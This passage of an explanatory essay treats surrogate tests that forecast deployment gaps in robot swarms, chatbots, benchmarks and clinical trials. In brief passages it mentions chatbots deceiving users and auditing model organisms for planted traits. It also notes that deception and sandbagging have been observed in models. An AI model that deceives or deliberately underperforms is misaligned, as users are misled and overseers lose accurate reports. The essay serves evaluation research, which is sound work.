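# When a stand-in test predicts the real deployment gap

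## What a surrogate gap is and why people measure one

A surrogate gap is the change in a system's score when its developers move it from the setting where they built it to a stand-in for the setting where people will use it. Developers measure this gap because the change they care about, the one that comes with real use, is often too expensive or risky to measure in advance, and sometimes impossible. Roboticists have long faced this problem, and people who test language models now face it too.

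A swarm of small wheeled robots gives a simple example. Twenty robots drive around an arena that contains black patches, which stand for food sources, and a white patch, which stands for a nest. A robot counts as collecting an object when it drives onto a black patch and then onto the white one, and the swarm's score is the number of objects it collects in a run. An optimisation program designs the robots' control software by generating many candidate controllers, running them in a simulator, and keeping the ones that score highest. This simulator, simulator A, computes moment by moment what the robots' sensors would read and where their wheels would carry them. The researchers then run the winning controller in simulator B, which played no part in the design, and finally on real robots.

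Ligot and Birattari studied this sequence in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (2022). Their A and B are two configurations of the same simulator. B adds more random error to the wheel speeds and light sensors than A does, and its robots more often fail to locate their neighbours. They call B a pseudo-reality because it stands in for reality in the test.

Researchers test a controller in B because the optimisation program selected it for its score in A, so part of that score may depend on peculiarities of A. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) describe one such peculiarity in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*. Their simulated robots slip along walls and past each other, while real robots stick more easily, probably because the simulator models friction too crudely. A controller that relies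 on slipping out of corners will do well in A and badly in the arena. Researchers hope that a controller that relies heavily on the details of A will also lose points in B, where the details differ. But B changes the noise and keeps A's friction, so a controller that exploits the friction might lose no points in B and then get stuck against a real wall.

### The two gaps

The simulator in which the controller took shape is the *development setting*, or home. The *surrogate* is the environment, dataset or model that testers use in place of the real thing, here simulator B. The *target* is the real deployment, population or system that they care about, here the physical swarm. Write H for the system's score at home, S for its score on the surrogate and T for its score on the target. Then:

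- surrogate gap = H − S
- real gap = H − T

Suppose that two controllers get the following scores, in objects collected per run (the numbers are invented):

| | Simulator A (H) | Simulator B (S) | Real robots (T) | Surrogate gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 100 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Controller 2 | 80 | 75 | 72 | 5 | 8 |

Simulator B understates both losses, but it shows, before any robot is tested, that controller 1 is more fragile. A surrogate *tracks* the target in a stated respect when the surrogate gap predicts the real gap in that respect. In the table, the surrogate tracks which controller loses more, but not how much either one loses.

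The real gap (H − T) minus the surrogate gap (H − S) equals S − T, so the home score cancels out. The surrogate gap therefore estimates the exact size of the real gap only as accurately as the surrogate score estimates the target score. Because H enters both gaps, they will tend to rise and fall together across systems whose home scores vary widely, even if S and T are unrelated. Anyone who finds a linear relationship between the two gaps should also check that S predicts T.

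*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, such as in how objects move and how sensors respond. It uses "performance gap" for the absolute difference between a controller's scores in simulation and in reality. For a controller whose home is the simulator, the performance gap is the size of the real gap defined above, without its sign. The sign is worth keeping because a system can do better away from home and because some scores count bad behaviour. If a chatbot gives deceptive answers in 2 of every 1,000 test conversations at home and in 5 of every 1,000 on the surrogate, the surrogate gap is −3 per 1,000, and the minus sign means that the chatbot behaved worse on the surrogate. Ligot and Birattari also report the drop as a fraction of the simulation score, (H − T)/H in the present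 notation, so that they can combine tasks with different scales. By that measure, the controllers in the table lose 40% and 10%.

### Distribution shift

Outside robotics, the environment that changes is usually a body of data. Developers train a machine learning system on examples with a certain mix of inputs and correct answers, which statisticians call a distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used in development and the data the system later receives. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it as a change between the training and deployment stages. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes it as p_train ≠ p_test, where p is the probability of each combination of input and answer.

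The mix can change in several ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same, as when a program trained to find pedestrians in summer photographs has to find them in snow. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, as when a website rewrites its rules and a message that was acceptable last year now counts as abuse. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when a hospital moves a diagnostic program from a specialist ward, where half the patients have the disease, to a general clinic, where hardly anyone does.

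A shift is a change in the data, while a gap is a difference in scores, and either can be large while the other is small. A program that ignores the background of a photograph scores the same when the background turns white. Aljalbout and colleagues make a similar point about robots, noting that a controller can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the inaccuracies. Testers who build a surrogate choose a shift and measure how much it lowers the score. They don't choose the shift that occurs in deployment, which may not hurt the same systems.

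### Why not test the real thing?

The most common reason for using a simulator as a stand-in is that testing physical robots takes more time and labor. Hasselmann and colleagues ran each design method ten times on each of five tasks, so every method produced fifty controllers for a swarm of 20 robots. A computer can test fifty controllers in simulation unattended. With physical robots, few tests can run in parallel, and people often have to log the outcomes by hand and carefully reset the scene each time (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025). A simulator also lets researchers repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with a physical robot.

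Other tests are dangerous, because a controller that fails on a real machine can harm the machine, its surroundings and anyone nearby. Collecting data can be dangerous too, since the conditions that matter most to a safety case may be ones nobody wants to cause on purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that some data for safety-critical systems is too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

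Sometimes the real test comes too late to be useful. A company that wants to know how often a new chatbot will deceive its users can count the cases after release, but by then the users have been deceived. The company needs a figure it can use when deciding whether to release the chatbot.

Sometimes the real case does not yet exist when researchers need to study it. The standard example is supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its human supervisors could not reliably judge whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run. Researchers who want to work on that problem before they have such a model must study something that resembles it.

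### Whether anyone can measure the target afterwards

The stand-ins in use today differ in many ways, but the most important is whether anyone can later measure T. If so, researchers can do a *paired evaluation*, in which they run the same systems on the surrogate and the target and compare the two gaps. Doing this for every system would make the surrogate pointless, so a team checks the surrogate on systems that have been through the real test, then relies on it alone for the next system, assuming that the new system resembles the old ones. If nobody can measure T, the prediction depends on an argument that the surrogate and target are alike in the ways that matter for the prediction.

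A *held-out simulator* is one that the designers kept out of the design process, like simulator B. Its target is a physical robot, which anyone with the robots, the arena and enough time can measure.

Testers create *altered datasets* by artificially changing the examples they would normally use to score a system. They might blur or darken photographs to stand in for the effects of weather and cheap cameras. The target can be measured here too if someone collects and labels natural examples, which is easy for fog but harder for rare accidents.

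*Simulated users* stand in for the people who talk to a language-model agent. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools. The model writes a command, such as a request to look up an order, other software runs it, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a second language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that the agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the expected state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

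Testers can measure this target by having people take over the customer's part. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, keeping the agent and the scoring rule the same. But their participants were acting from written instructions about a flight they did not need, so even this "real" score does not come from customers with their own money at stake.

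*Replayed traffic* takes real conversations between people and an existing chatbot and has a new model reply in the old one's place. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sample conversations from the current model's users and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. They search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour they have not seen before, then decide how to measure each kind and estimate how common it will be. If the company releases the model, they measure its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with their estimates.

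The target can therefore be measured, but only after the decision that the forecast was meant to inform, and only for behaviour common enough to appear in a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a sample of a million will probably miss. A company may be unable in practice to measure the target for very rare failures, even though it holds all the records.

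The obstacle is more fundamental in the *weak-to-strong setup*. This setup depends on fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. The weak model stands for human supervisors, and the strong one for a system more capable than they are. The researchers measure how much the strong model loses by learning from the weak model's answers instead of the true ones. They report this as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the fraction of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true answers that a method closes.

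They can calculate this because they have the true answers, which they would not have in the case the experiment stands for. Burns and colleagues observe that there will be no true labels to train on or score against for tasks humans cannot evaluate. So T is missing, and so is H, the score the more capable system would have reached with perfect supervision. Waiting for more capable systems helps only on tasks where something other than human judgement settles the answer, as a computed solution does for a chess puzzle.

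*Model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately fine-tune to show an unwanted trait, fall between the two groups. Researchers use them to test whether an auditing tool can find the hidden trait from a model's outputs or internal workings. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the planted trait as a simplified proxy for undesired behaviour that emerges unintentionally. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that these tests assume the planted models are representative enough of deployed ones for the findings to carry over.

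For some traits, a tool that finds planted cases could also be tried on natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues list deception and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, among the behaviours that people have already observed in models without planting them. But auditors most want such tools for traits that nobody has noticed yet, and for those they have no known cases to test the tool on. If the tool finds nothing in a deployed model, they cannot tell whether the model lacks such traits or the tool missed them.

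## Stating what the surrogate is meant to predict

People who say that a surrogate predicts the real gap may mean any of four things, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another. Suppose a company's support chatbot resolves fewer requests from real customers than it did in development, and the company uses simulated customers to forecast the drop. A manager who has promised clients a minimum success rate needs to know the *size* of the drop. An engineer about to install an update may need only the *direction* of the change, whether the chatbot will do better or worse. Someone choosing among five competing chatbots needs their *ranking*. A researcher who has retrained the chatbot to reduce the drop needs the *effect of the intervention*, such as how many points the retraining will recover with real customers if it recovers eight with simulated ones.

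A surrogate that got every size exactly right would also get the direction, the ranking and the effect of any repair right. Real surrogates make errors, so they can be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, a surrogate that understates every loss by exactly ten points is badly wrong about size, but it ranks the losses perfectly and gives the right effect for any repair. It is unreliable for direction, because it shows a gain wherever the real loss is smaller than ten points.

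### Five systems measured twice

Suppose that a team has run five systems on both the surrogate and the target, with these results in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

| System | Surrogate drop | Real drop | Real minus surrogate | Real ÷ surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 27 | 12 | 1.8 |

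The simplest measure of the error's size is the mean error, the average of the differences in the fourth column. It is 10.2, so the surrogate understates the real drop by about ten points on average. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in a mean error, so testers should also report the mean absolute error, which ignores the signs. Here the two figures are equal because all the errors have the same sign.

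Points are a poor unit for rare events. If a forecast puts a chatbot's rate of abusive replies at 1 in 10,000 and the real rate turns out to be 1 in 1,000, the error is only 0.09 percentage points, but users meet ten times as much abuse as the company expected. The *multiplicative error* is the factor by which a forecast misses, in either direction. It is 10 in this case, and 1 for a perfect forecast. To average it over N forecasts, testers take logarithms first:

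typical factor = exp[ (1/N) × Σ |ln(forecast ÷ actual)| ]

Forecasts of twice the true rate and half the true rate then count as equally wrong. The formula doesn't work when either number is zero, which happens often with rare behaviour and small samples. For the five drops in the table, the typical factor is about 2.3. But the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.8 down the table while the difference stays between 9 and 12 points, so "about ten points too low" describes this surrogate better than any single factor.

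Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the surrogate change and the real change have the same sign. All five systems got worse both on the surrogate test and in deployment, so the score is five out of five. However, anyone who guessed that systems do worse in deployment would have scored the same.

For ranking, researchers usually report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line; for the table it is about 0.98. Adding ten points to every real drop, or doubling them all, would not change *r*, so it doesn't show how large the drops are. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to the ranks, and here it is 1 because both columns put the systems in the same order.

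Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found neither Pearson's *r* nor Spearman's coefficient sufficient for comparing a simulator with real robots. They wanted a controller that beats another on the robot to beat it in the simulator too, but did not need the simulator to reproduce the real scores exactly. Pearson's *r* penalises a simulator that orders every controller correctly if its scores don't rise linearly with the real ones. When controllers are of similar quality, noise in their real scores can also change *r* substantially. Spearman's coefficient ignores how far apart the scores are, so swapping two nearly equal controllers can lower it as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

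Their alternative, the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), weights each mistake by what it would cost in reality. Let T be the real score, or in the present example the real drop:

violation(i, j) = |T_i − T_j| if the surrogate puts systems i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j violation(i, j)

For each system, the tester takes the largest real difference among the pairs that the surrogate orders wrongly, then averages these figures over the systems. Lower is better, and the table scores zero. A low MMRV means that the surrogate's ranking mistakes involve small real differences, but this may be only because the systems hardly differ. If five controllers all succeed in 80 to 82% of real attempts, a simulator that orders them at random will still have an MMRV of at most 0.02.

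Anyone who claims that a surrogate ranks systems correctly should say whether it ranks them by score or by drop in score. A system that falls from 90 to 75 drops more than one that falls from 60 to 55, but it is still the better system to deploy.

### A repair that works only on the surrogate

With a correlation of 0.98, the team might feel entitled to fit a line through its five points and use it for forecasts. The line is

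real drop ≈ 8.8 + 1.15 × surrogate drop

and it misses the five real drops by about one point on average. Now the team modifies system 5, the worst of them, and its surrogate drop falls from 15 points to 7. The line predicts that its real drop will fall from about 26 to about 17, a gain of roughly 9 points. When the team measures the modified system on the target, the drop has gone from 27 to 26.

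This could happen if the simulated customers write long, orderly messages, real customers write short, muddled ones, and the engineers improved how the chatbot handles long messages. The original five systems differed in general ability, which helps with both kinds of customer, but this modification would help only with the simulated ones.

If the team replaces the old system 5 with the new one and recalculates, *r* falls from 0.98 to 0.51 and Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.7. On the surrogate, the new system 5 seems to lose less than systems 3 and 4, but it actually loses 6 points more than system 3 and 5 more than system 4. The largest violations for the five systems are therefore 0, 0, 6, 5 and 6, and the MMRV rises from zero to 3.4 points. The team could not have foreseen this from the measurements on the original systems, because none of them involved changing a system and measuring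 it again.

### Why correlation flatters a surrogate

Part of the trouble is arithmetic. Suppose that the real drop equals the surrogate drop plus a constant plus a random error that has nothing to do with the surrogate drop. Let σ be the standard deviation of the surrogate drops across systems, a measure of how far they spread around their average, and let ε be the standard deviation of the error. Then

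r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

With an error of 3 points, *r* is 0.98 for systems whose drops have a spread of 15 points, 0.71 for a spread of 3, and 0.32 for a spread of 1. The surrogate is equally accurate in all these cases. A researcher validating a surrogate will naturally use whatever systems are available, old and new, weak and strong, and so get a wide spread and a high correlation. The developer who later uses it is often choosing between two versions of the same system that differ by a point or two. The relevant figure for that choice is the 3-point error rather than the correlation of 0.98.

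The other part concerns causes. A surrogate can rank existing systems well because general ability affects both scores, yet mislead about an intervention that raises the surrogate score by some other route. More capable systems do better on most tests, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate across systems that differ a lot in capability. Similarly, marks in French probably predict marks in chemistry in a large school, since some pupils study more than others and study helps in both subjects, but a month of extra French lessons will not raise anyone's mark in chemistry.

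### The forecast that nothing changes

Whether an error of ten points is good depends on how well people could have guessed without the surrogate. The simplest guess is that the five original systems will do as well with real customers as they did in their original tests. That guess misses by 19.4 points on average, against 10.2 for the surrogate, so the surrogate is still worth having despite its bias.

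For the repair, the same guess predicts no real effect, which is wrong by 1 point. Reading the effect directly from the surrogate gives a forecast of 8 points, which is wrong by 7, and the fitted line is wrong by about 8. The surrogate is therefore worse than the baseline at predicting the effect of an intervention, even though it is clearly better at predicting size. OpenAI's researchers use a baseline of this kind for their release forecasts.

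Other claims need different baselines. For direction, the baseline is to always predict the more common direction. If nine updates in ten have improved the chatbot, a test that predicts the sign correctly nine times in ten does no better than that baseline. For ranking, the baseline is the order given by the home scores, which are already available, and the surrogate has to improve on it. Simulator B did so in the earlier example of two robot controllers. Controller 1 did better than controller 2 in the simulator where controller 1 was designed, but worse both in simulator B and on the physical robots.

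### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have faced the problem of the failed repair for decades. Waiting to see whether patients live longer makes a trial slow and expensive, so investigators often measure something that responds sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this measure a *surrogate endpoint* and the outcome that matters to the patient the *true endpoint*. Because a trial is meant to show what a treatment does, the claim made for a surrogate is nearly always about the effect of an intervention.

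The best-known failure comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the 1980s. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than survivors without them. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, believing the drugs would prevent deaths. The CAST investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats had been suppressed to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats, which were the surrogate, but more than doubled the death rate.

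Fleming and DeMets argued in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996) that a measure is not a valid surrogate just because it correlates with the outcome. They described several ways a treatment can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing the harm. The disease may cause harm by several routes, and the treatment may block only the one that passes through the surrogate. Or the treatment may have effects of its own, unrelated to the disease. CAST fits this last description, since drugs of the type it tested can themselves provoke fatal heart rhythms. Hormone replacement therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a placebo-controlled trial of estrogen with progestin found more cardiac events among the women who took it.

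The statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a formal standard in 1989. As *Informed decision-making*, a review of these methods, explains, Prentice wanted a test for "no effect on the surrogate" to serve as a valid test for "no effect on the true endpoint". The surrogate must therefore help to predict the true endpoint, and it must also capture all of the treatment's influence on it. If S is now a patient's surrogate endpoint, T the true endpoint and Z the treatment the patient received, a simplified version of this central condition is

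P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the forecast. In CAST it would have changed the forecast a lot, because among patients whose irregular beats had been suppressed, those still taking the drug were in more danger.

Prentice's standard helps in thinking about what could go wrong, but it is hard to apply. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a software guide for such analyses, notes that single trials usually lack the statistical power to verify the condition. An investigator has to show that the treatment has no remaining influence on the outcome once the surrogate is known, and a small trial may miss such an influence. Meeting the condition doesn't prove that a surrogate is valid either. Some other factor, such as a patient's general health, may affect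 both the surrogate and the outcome, and *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that the condition does not account for such common causes. The result can be a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, suggested instead that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

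Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and their colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing condition with two associations that investigators can estimate from a collection of trials. The first is across patients, between their surrogate values and their outcomes after adjusting for treatment. The second is across trials, between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint. If investigators plot these two effects against each other, with one point per trial, and the points lie close to a line, they can use the line to forecast a new treatment's effect on the true endpoint from its effect on the surrogate. The scatter around the line shows how far off the forecast may be. *Uncertainty in the Bayesian meta-analysis of normally distributed surrogate endpoints* lists both associations as requirements for validating a surrogate. The link between irregular heartbeats and death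 was an association across patients, but doctors acted as if it were an association across trials.

A comparison of many AI systems or robot controllers is like a study across patients. To get the equivalent of a trial, researchers must apply an intervention to a system and measure the change on both the surrogate and the target. A laboratory that has run thirty controllers in its simulator and on its robots, but has never measured the effect of a modification in both places, may know a good deal about how controllers rank but has no direct evidence that a gain in the simulator will carry over to the robots. Even several trials may not be enough if the next intervention works differently from the earlier ones. For example, a line fitted to drugs that slow tumour growth gives little reason for confidence about a drug that shrinks tumours but also damages the heart.

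### Two models with nearly the same index score

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks used to test AI models, are surrogates too, and buyers use them mainly to rank models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has also built a set of tasks from its own daily work, which is closer to a target. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task, with no human help.

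Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 169.

The index was a fair guide for this pair, but close index scores do not guarantee close results on real work. If two other models were a fraction of a point apart on the index but 15 points apart on the real tasks, a buyer who relied on the index would treat them as interchangeable.

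The MMRV would not describe such a failure well, because it accounts for the real gap between two systems but not for their gap on the surrogate. If the worse model were slightly ahead on the index, the pair would count as a violation of 15 points, but if the better model were slightly ahead, it would count as no violation. Testers who care about close choices should therefore also report how large the real differences are among systems with equal surrogate scores.

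The index may well be more reliable across a wider range of models. In the same round, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even on the well-defined tasks that the leading closed models handled best. Leading models with nearly the same total can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down by subject and gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. An office that does more programming than proofs could see a clear difference between such models.

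Ranking at the top of the index also doesn't show that a model's work is good enough to use. Hong and colleagues consider a score of 65% a failed task because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, and they would hand a task over to a model only at 100%. In November 2026 Epoch AI published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the index. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

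## Finding the assumption that justifies the inference

Every forecast of a real score from a surrogate score depends on an assumption about how the two are connected. Without one, a surrogate result guarantees nothing about the target, however closely the two resemble each other. A team might assume that its surrogates and the target are like random draws from one pool of environments, that the same cause lowers the score in both, or that the surrogate is at least as hard as the target. These assumptions support different conclusions and fail in different ways.

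### Why resemblance is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies programs that learn from labelled examples in one setting and then have to label examples from another, where they receive only the inputs. One of its constructions places the inputs at evenly spaced points along a line. The development data occupy the odd-numbered points, where the right answer is always 0, and the deployment data occupy the even-numbered points, where it is always 1. With 1,000 points of each kind, any stretch of the line contains the same share of both datasets to within one part in a thousand. The same rule also gives the right answer in both settings, 1 for even points and 0 for odd points.

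But suppose the program can only learn rules of the form "answer 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right". The cut-off that makes no mistakes on the development data lies at the far left of the line, and it gets nearly every deployment example wrong. A surrogate made of new odd-numbered points would show no gap.

The general proof uses two imaginary worlds. The right answers are the same in both worlds for every example that anyone has labelled, and opposite for every deployment example. Whatever the program answers, its deployment error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. No learning method can tell the worlds apart, because the available data are identical in both. Testing on a surrogate can't tell them apart either, because a surrogate is just another set of labelled examples. A program with a 10% deployment error rate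 in one world has a 90% rate in the other, but its surrogate score is the same in both.

The proof requires unlabelled deployment inputs, but some overlap between these and the labelled inputs may not help much. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a program needs grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. The version in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) assumes that the usual measure does not distinguish the two sets of inputs, that both sets share the same labelling rule, and that some rule the program could learn makes no mistakes on the deployment inputs.

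Guarantees do exist under other assumptions. Ben-David and several co-authors had shown in 2006 that for any rule the program can learn,

|error on the target − error at home| ≤ d + λ

Here *d* measures how different the unlabelled home and target inputs look, and λ is the lowest total error, home plus target, that any single learnable rule could achieve. If both are small, so is the real gap. Testers can estimate *d* from unlabelled deployment inputs, but λ depends on the correct labels for those inputs. In the odd-and-even example, *d* is almost 0 and λ is almost 1, so the formula allows total failure on the target. The 2010 theorems show that neither a small *d* nor a small λ is enough on its own, even when the labelling rule stays the same.

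Much of the work in building a surrogate is making it look like the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that making inputs look similar cannot create labels where the source data contain no information. For example, a company can give its simulated customers realistic spelling mistakes and still not know whether real customers would want the same replies as the simulated ones.

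### Draws from one pool

Suppose a company picks 20 hospitals at random from a national register, tests its diagnostic program in 19 of them, and wants to know how the program will do in the last. The 19 hospitals are surrogates and the last is the target. Chance alone decided which hospital would be last, so the 20 gaps are equally likely to come in any order. Statisticians call such quantities *exchangeable*.

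This premise limits the size of the real gap without any further assumption about how gaps vary. With K surrogates there are K + 1 gaps, counting the real one. Leaving ties aside, one of these gaps is the largest, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Therefore

P(real gap exceeds every surrogate gap) = 1/(K + 1)

With four surrogates, there is a 20% chance that the real gap is larger than any gap the testers saw. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 surrogates, and reducing it to 1% takes 99. By the same argument, the real gap has a 2/(K + 1) chance of exceeding the second-largest of K surrogate gaps, so a team with 39 surrogates can ignore the largest gap and still have only a 5% chance that the real gap exceeds the second-largest.

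The formula doesn't limit how large the drop can be in the unlucky cases. If the worst of the 19 hospitals lost 12 points, the twentieth could lose 13 or 60. The 5% is also an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a team that happened to draw 19 unusually easy hospitals runs a higher risk and has no way of knowing it.

Testers can apply the same reasoning to systems. In the earlier example of five systems measured twice, the surrogate understated the real drop by 9 to 12 points. If a sixth system came from the same pool, the chance of an error above 12 points would be one in six. The error for the repaired version of system 5 was 19 points, but that version did not come from the same pool, because its engineers had changed it in a way that helped only with simulated customers. Choosing the version with the smallest surrogate gap also breaks exchangeability, because the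 choice depends on the surrogate gaps and not on the target gap.

Surrogates are rarely drawn at random. A robotics team is more likely to have 19 simulators that share physics code, or whose developers learned from the same textbooks. Two simulators with common code resemble each other more than either resembles a real arena, but exchangeability requires every pair in the set to be equally related. If all 19 were copies of one program, they would produce the same gap, and the chance that the real gap exceeded it would be one in two. If they fell into four families with nearly identical results within each family, and reality were like a fifth family, the chance that the real gap exceeded all of theirs would be one in five.

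If the simulators share only part of their code, and that part accounts for half the variance in their gaps, the real gap exceeds all 19 simulated gaps about 15% of the time, roughly three times the rate for independent simulators. This assumes that gaps follow a normal distribution with the same mean and spread in simulation and reality.

Even that figure holds only if reality is no harsher than the simulators on average. If a hundred simulators all leave out the same thing, such as the friction that makes real robots stick to walls, they may all understate the loss. Similarly, ten simulated customers with different invented biographies may be closer to one independent draw than to ten if the same language model plays them all.

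### One cause behind both gaps

A team with a single surrogate can't use the counting argument, but it may know why its system's score drops. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a program that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was a useful clue in the photographs. The program would lose that clue in a clinic that photographs patients before a doctor examines them. Testers could imitate the clinic by digitally erasing the ink.

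```
testers erase the ink ───────────┐
                                 ├──> score falls on the surrogate
program relies on the ink ───────┤
                                 ├──> score falls in the clinic
clinic photographs have no ink ──┘
```

The program's reliance on ink contributes to both losses. If this diagram is complete, the surrogate correctly predicts that the program will do worse in the clinic, and it also predicts the effect of a repair that acts on the common cause. For example, retraining the program to ignore ink should shrink both losses. The two losses should be the same size only if ink is missing equally often in both settings. If erasing ink from every photograph lowers the program's score by 20 points, but only 60% of the clinic's photographs lack ink, the expected loss in the clinic is 12 points.

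The argument fails when something else contributes to only one of the losses. For example, the clinic might have a cheaper camera, which would add only to the real loss, or erasing might leave smears that cause the program to make errors, adding only to the surrogate loss.

Testers can look for such extra causes. They can check whether smears matter by erasing patches of bare skin, leaving the ink alone, and seeing whether the score changes. They can also erase the ink from half the photographs and see whether about half the loss appears. The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected cause, by training a version of the program on photographs without ink and measuring it both on the surrogate test and in the clinic. If its surrogate loss disappears but its clinic loss remains, ink was not the main problem in the clinic.

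Another check is to train several copies of one program, each with a different *seed*, the number that determines the random settings training starts from. The copies usually have nearly the same home score, so general ability can't explain much of any correlation between their other scores. If one mechanism makes some copies more fragile than others, the copies that lose more on the surrogate should also lose more on the target.

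D'Amour and colleagues compared several surrogates in this way. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on different kinds of damage, such as pixelation and motion blur, showed no clear correlation across the copies, and 30 copies of a larger model gave the same result. Samples of this size can't rule out a moderate correlation, and the average drops in accuracy under pixelation and motion blur may still have a common cause. But a developer could not have used pixelation scores to pick the copy that would do best on motion blur.

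D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to *underspecification*. Many programs fit the training data equally well, and the home score doesn't determine which one a training run produces. Even the mechanism can differ between copies. The researchers trained 100 copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, and every copy's judgments correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how closely each copy's associations between gender and profession followed the actual share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies. Evidence that one version relies on a shortcut therefore doesn't show whether the next version does, even if the developers changed nothing on purpose.

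The same problem appeared when the researchers tested predictors on a different human population. They built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic data, differing only in which markers they used from each group of near-duplicate markers. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so ranking the predictors on British participants helped very little in choosing one for the second group.

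### A test at least as hard as the target

Sometimes testers only need to show that the real gap is no larger than the surrogate gap. They might argue that a walking robot that loses 10 points on ice will lose at most 10 on a wet floor. If they are right, a small surrogate gap guarantees a small real gap, but a large surrogate gap leaves the size of the real one uncertain. The bound is little help in ranking systems, because two controllers that lose 30 and 20 points on the surrogate could lose 5 and 19 in reality.

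"At least as hard" has to be true for the particular method under test. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples in which two learning methods fare in opposite ways. In one version of their set-up, the development inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Both methods must again choose a cut-off and answer 1 to its left and 0 to its right.

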